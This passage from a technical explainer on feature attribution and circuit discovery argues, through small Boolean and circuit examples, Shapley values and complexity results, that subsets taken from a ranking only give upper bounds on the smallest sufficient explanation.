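At the input (1, 1, 1), keeping x₁ alone is enough to guarantee an output of 1, and so is keeping x₂ and x₃ together. Subsets cut from one ranking are nested, and neither of these subsets contains the other, so no ranking can produce both. A ranking that starts with x₁ needs one feature, and every other ranking needs two. The order x₂, x₁, x₃ is the worst because it stops at {x₂, x₁}, where x₂ isn't needed.

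The subset {x₂, x₃} is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient subset exists. The subset read off a ranking may be neither irreducible nor the smallest, so its size is only an upper bound on the smallest sufficient size.

Exact Shapley values don't solve this. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both present, or if x₃ is present together with x₄ or x₅. When all five are present and the baseline is all five absent, the Shapley values are 0.37 for x₃, 0.20 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.12 each for x₄ and x₅. x₃ ranks first because it has two partners, but both partners rank last. Adding features in ranked order therefore takes three features, x₃, x₁ and x₂, to reach an output of 1, although two would be enough.

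Ties can make the bound even looser. In a majority vote of 11 features that are all present, any six guarantee the result, so there are 462 smallest sufficient subsets. All 11 Shapley values are equal, so a threshold can select only none of the features or all 11.

Photographs often have several separate explanations too. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched directly for minimal sets of patches sufficient for a confident classification, and found about two non-overlapping sets per image. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) shows an image that the model still classifies correctly from either the highlighted region alone or everything outside it.

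Trying to delete features one at a time can shrink the subset taken from the ranking. In the five-feature model, deleting x₃ leaves {x₁, x₂}, which has the smallest possible size. But single deletions can miss a smaller subset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows this with a small circuit of six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The circuit combines all six with ⊕, which cancels equal values, so its output is x₂.

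| What "minimal" requires | Example | Why it may still be too large |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting at least one of the components breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 | Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5 |
| Deleting any single component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 | Deleting 2 and 3 together leaves the output intact |
| No smaller part of it works | Components 2 and 4 | A different, smaller circuit exists |
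| No smaller circuit exists anywhere | Component 1 | — |

Stronger guarantees require more tests. For a network with n components, Hadad and colleagues give a search that meets the weakest requirement in roughly log n tests, while ensuring that no single component can be deleted without breaking the circuit can take about n². For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that means about 15 tests versus about a billion. If adding components can never break a working circuit, passing the single-deletion check also means that no smaller part of the circuit works, but neural networks don't generally have that property.

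*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that finding the smallest subset for a neural network is NP-complete even when one fixed baseline replaces the missing features, so an exact search remains impractical. Experimenters therefore usually can't tell how far a size obtained from a ranking exceeds the true minimum, except on models small enough for them to try every subset.

Not knowing the true minimum matters less for comparing methods than for describing models. If one method needs 40 features to reach a target and another needs 60 on the same model and inputs, the first has the better ranking at that target, whatever the true minimum is. Elimadi's figures of 16,000 and 2,000 edges are upper bounds for two different models. The standard model might also have a 2,000-edge circuit with 95% faithfulness that EAP-IG's ranking doesn't reveal, so Elimadi limits the claim to the smallest circuit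 that a fixed procedure recovers.
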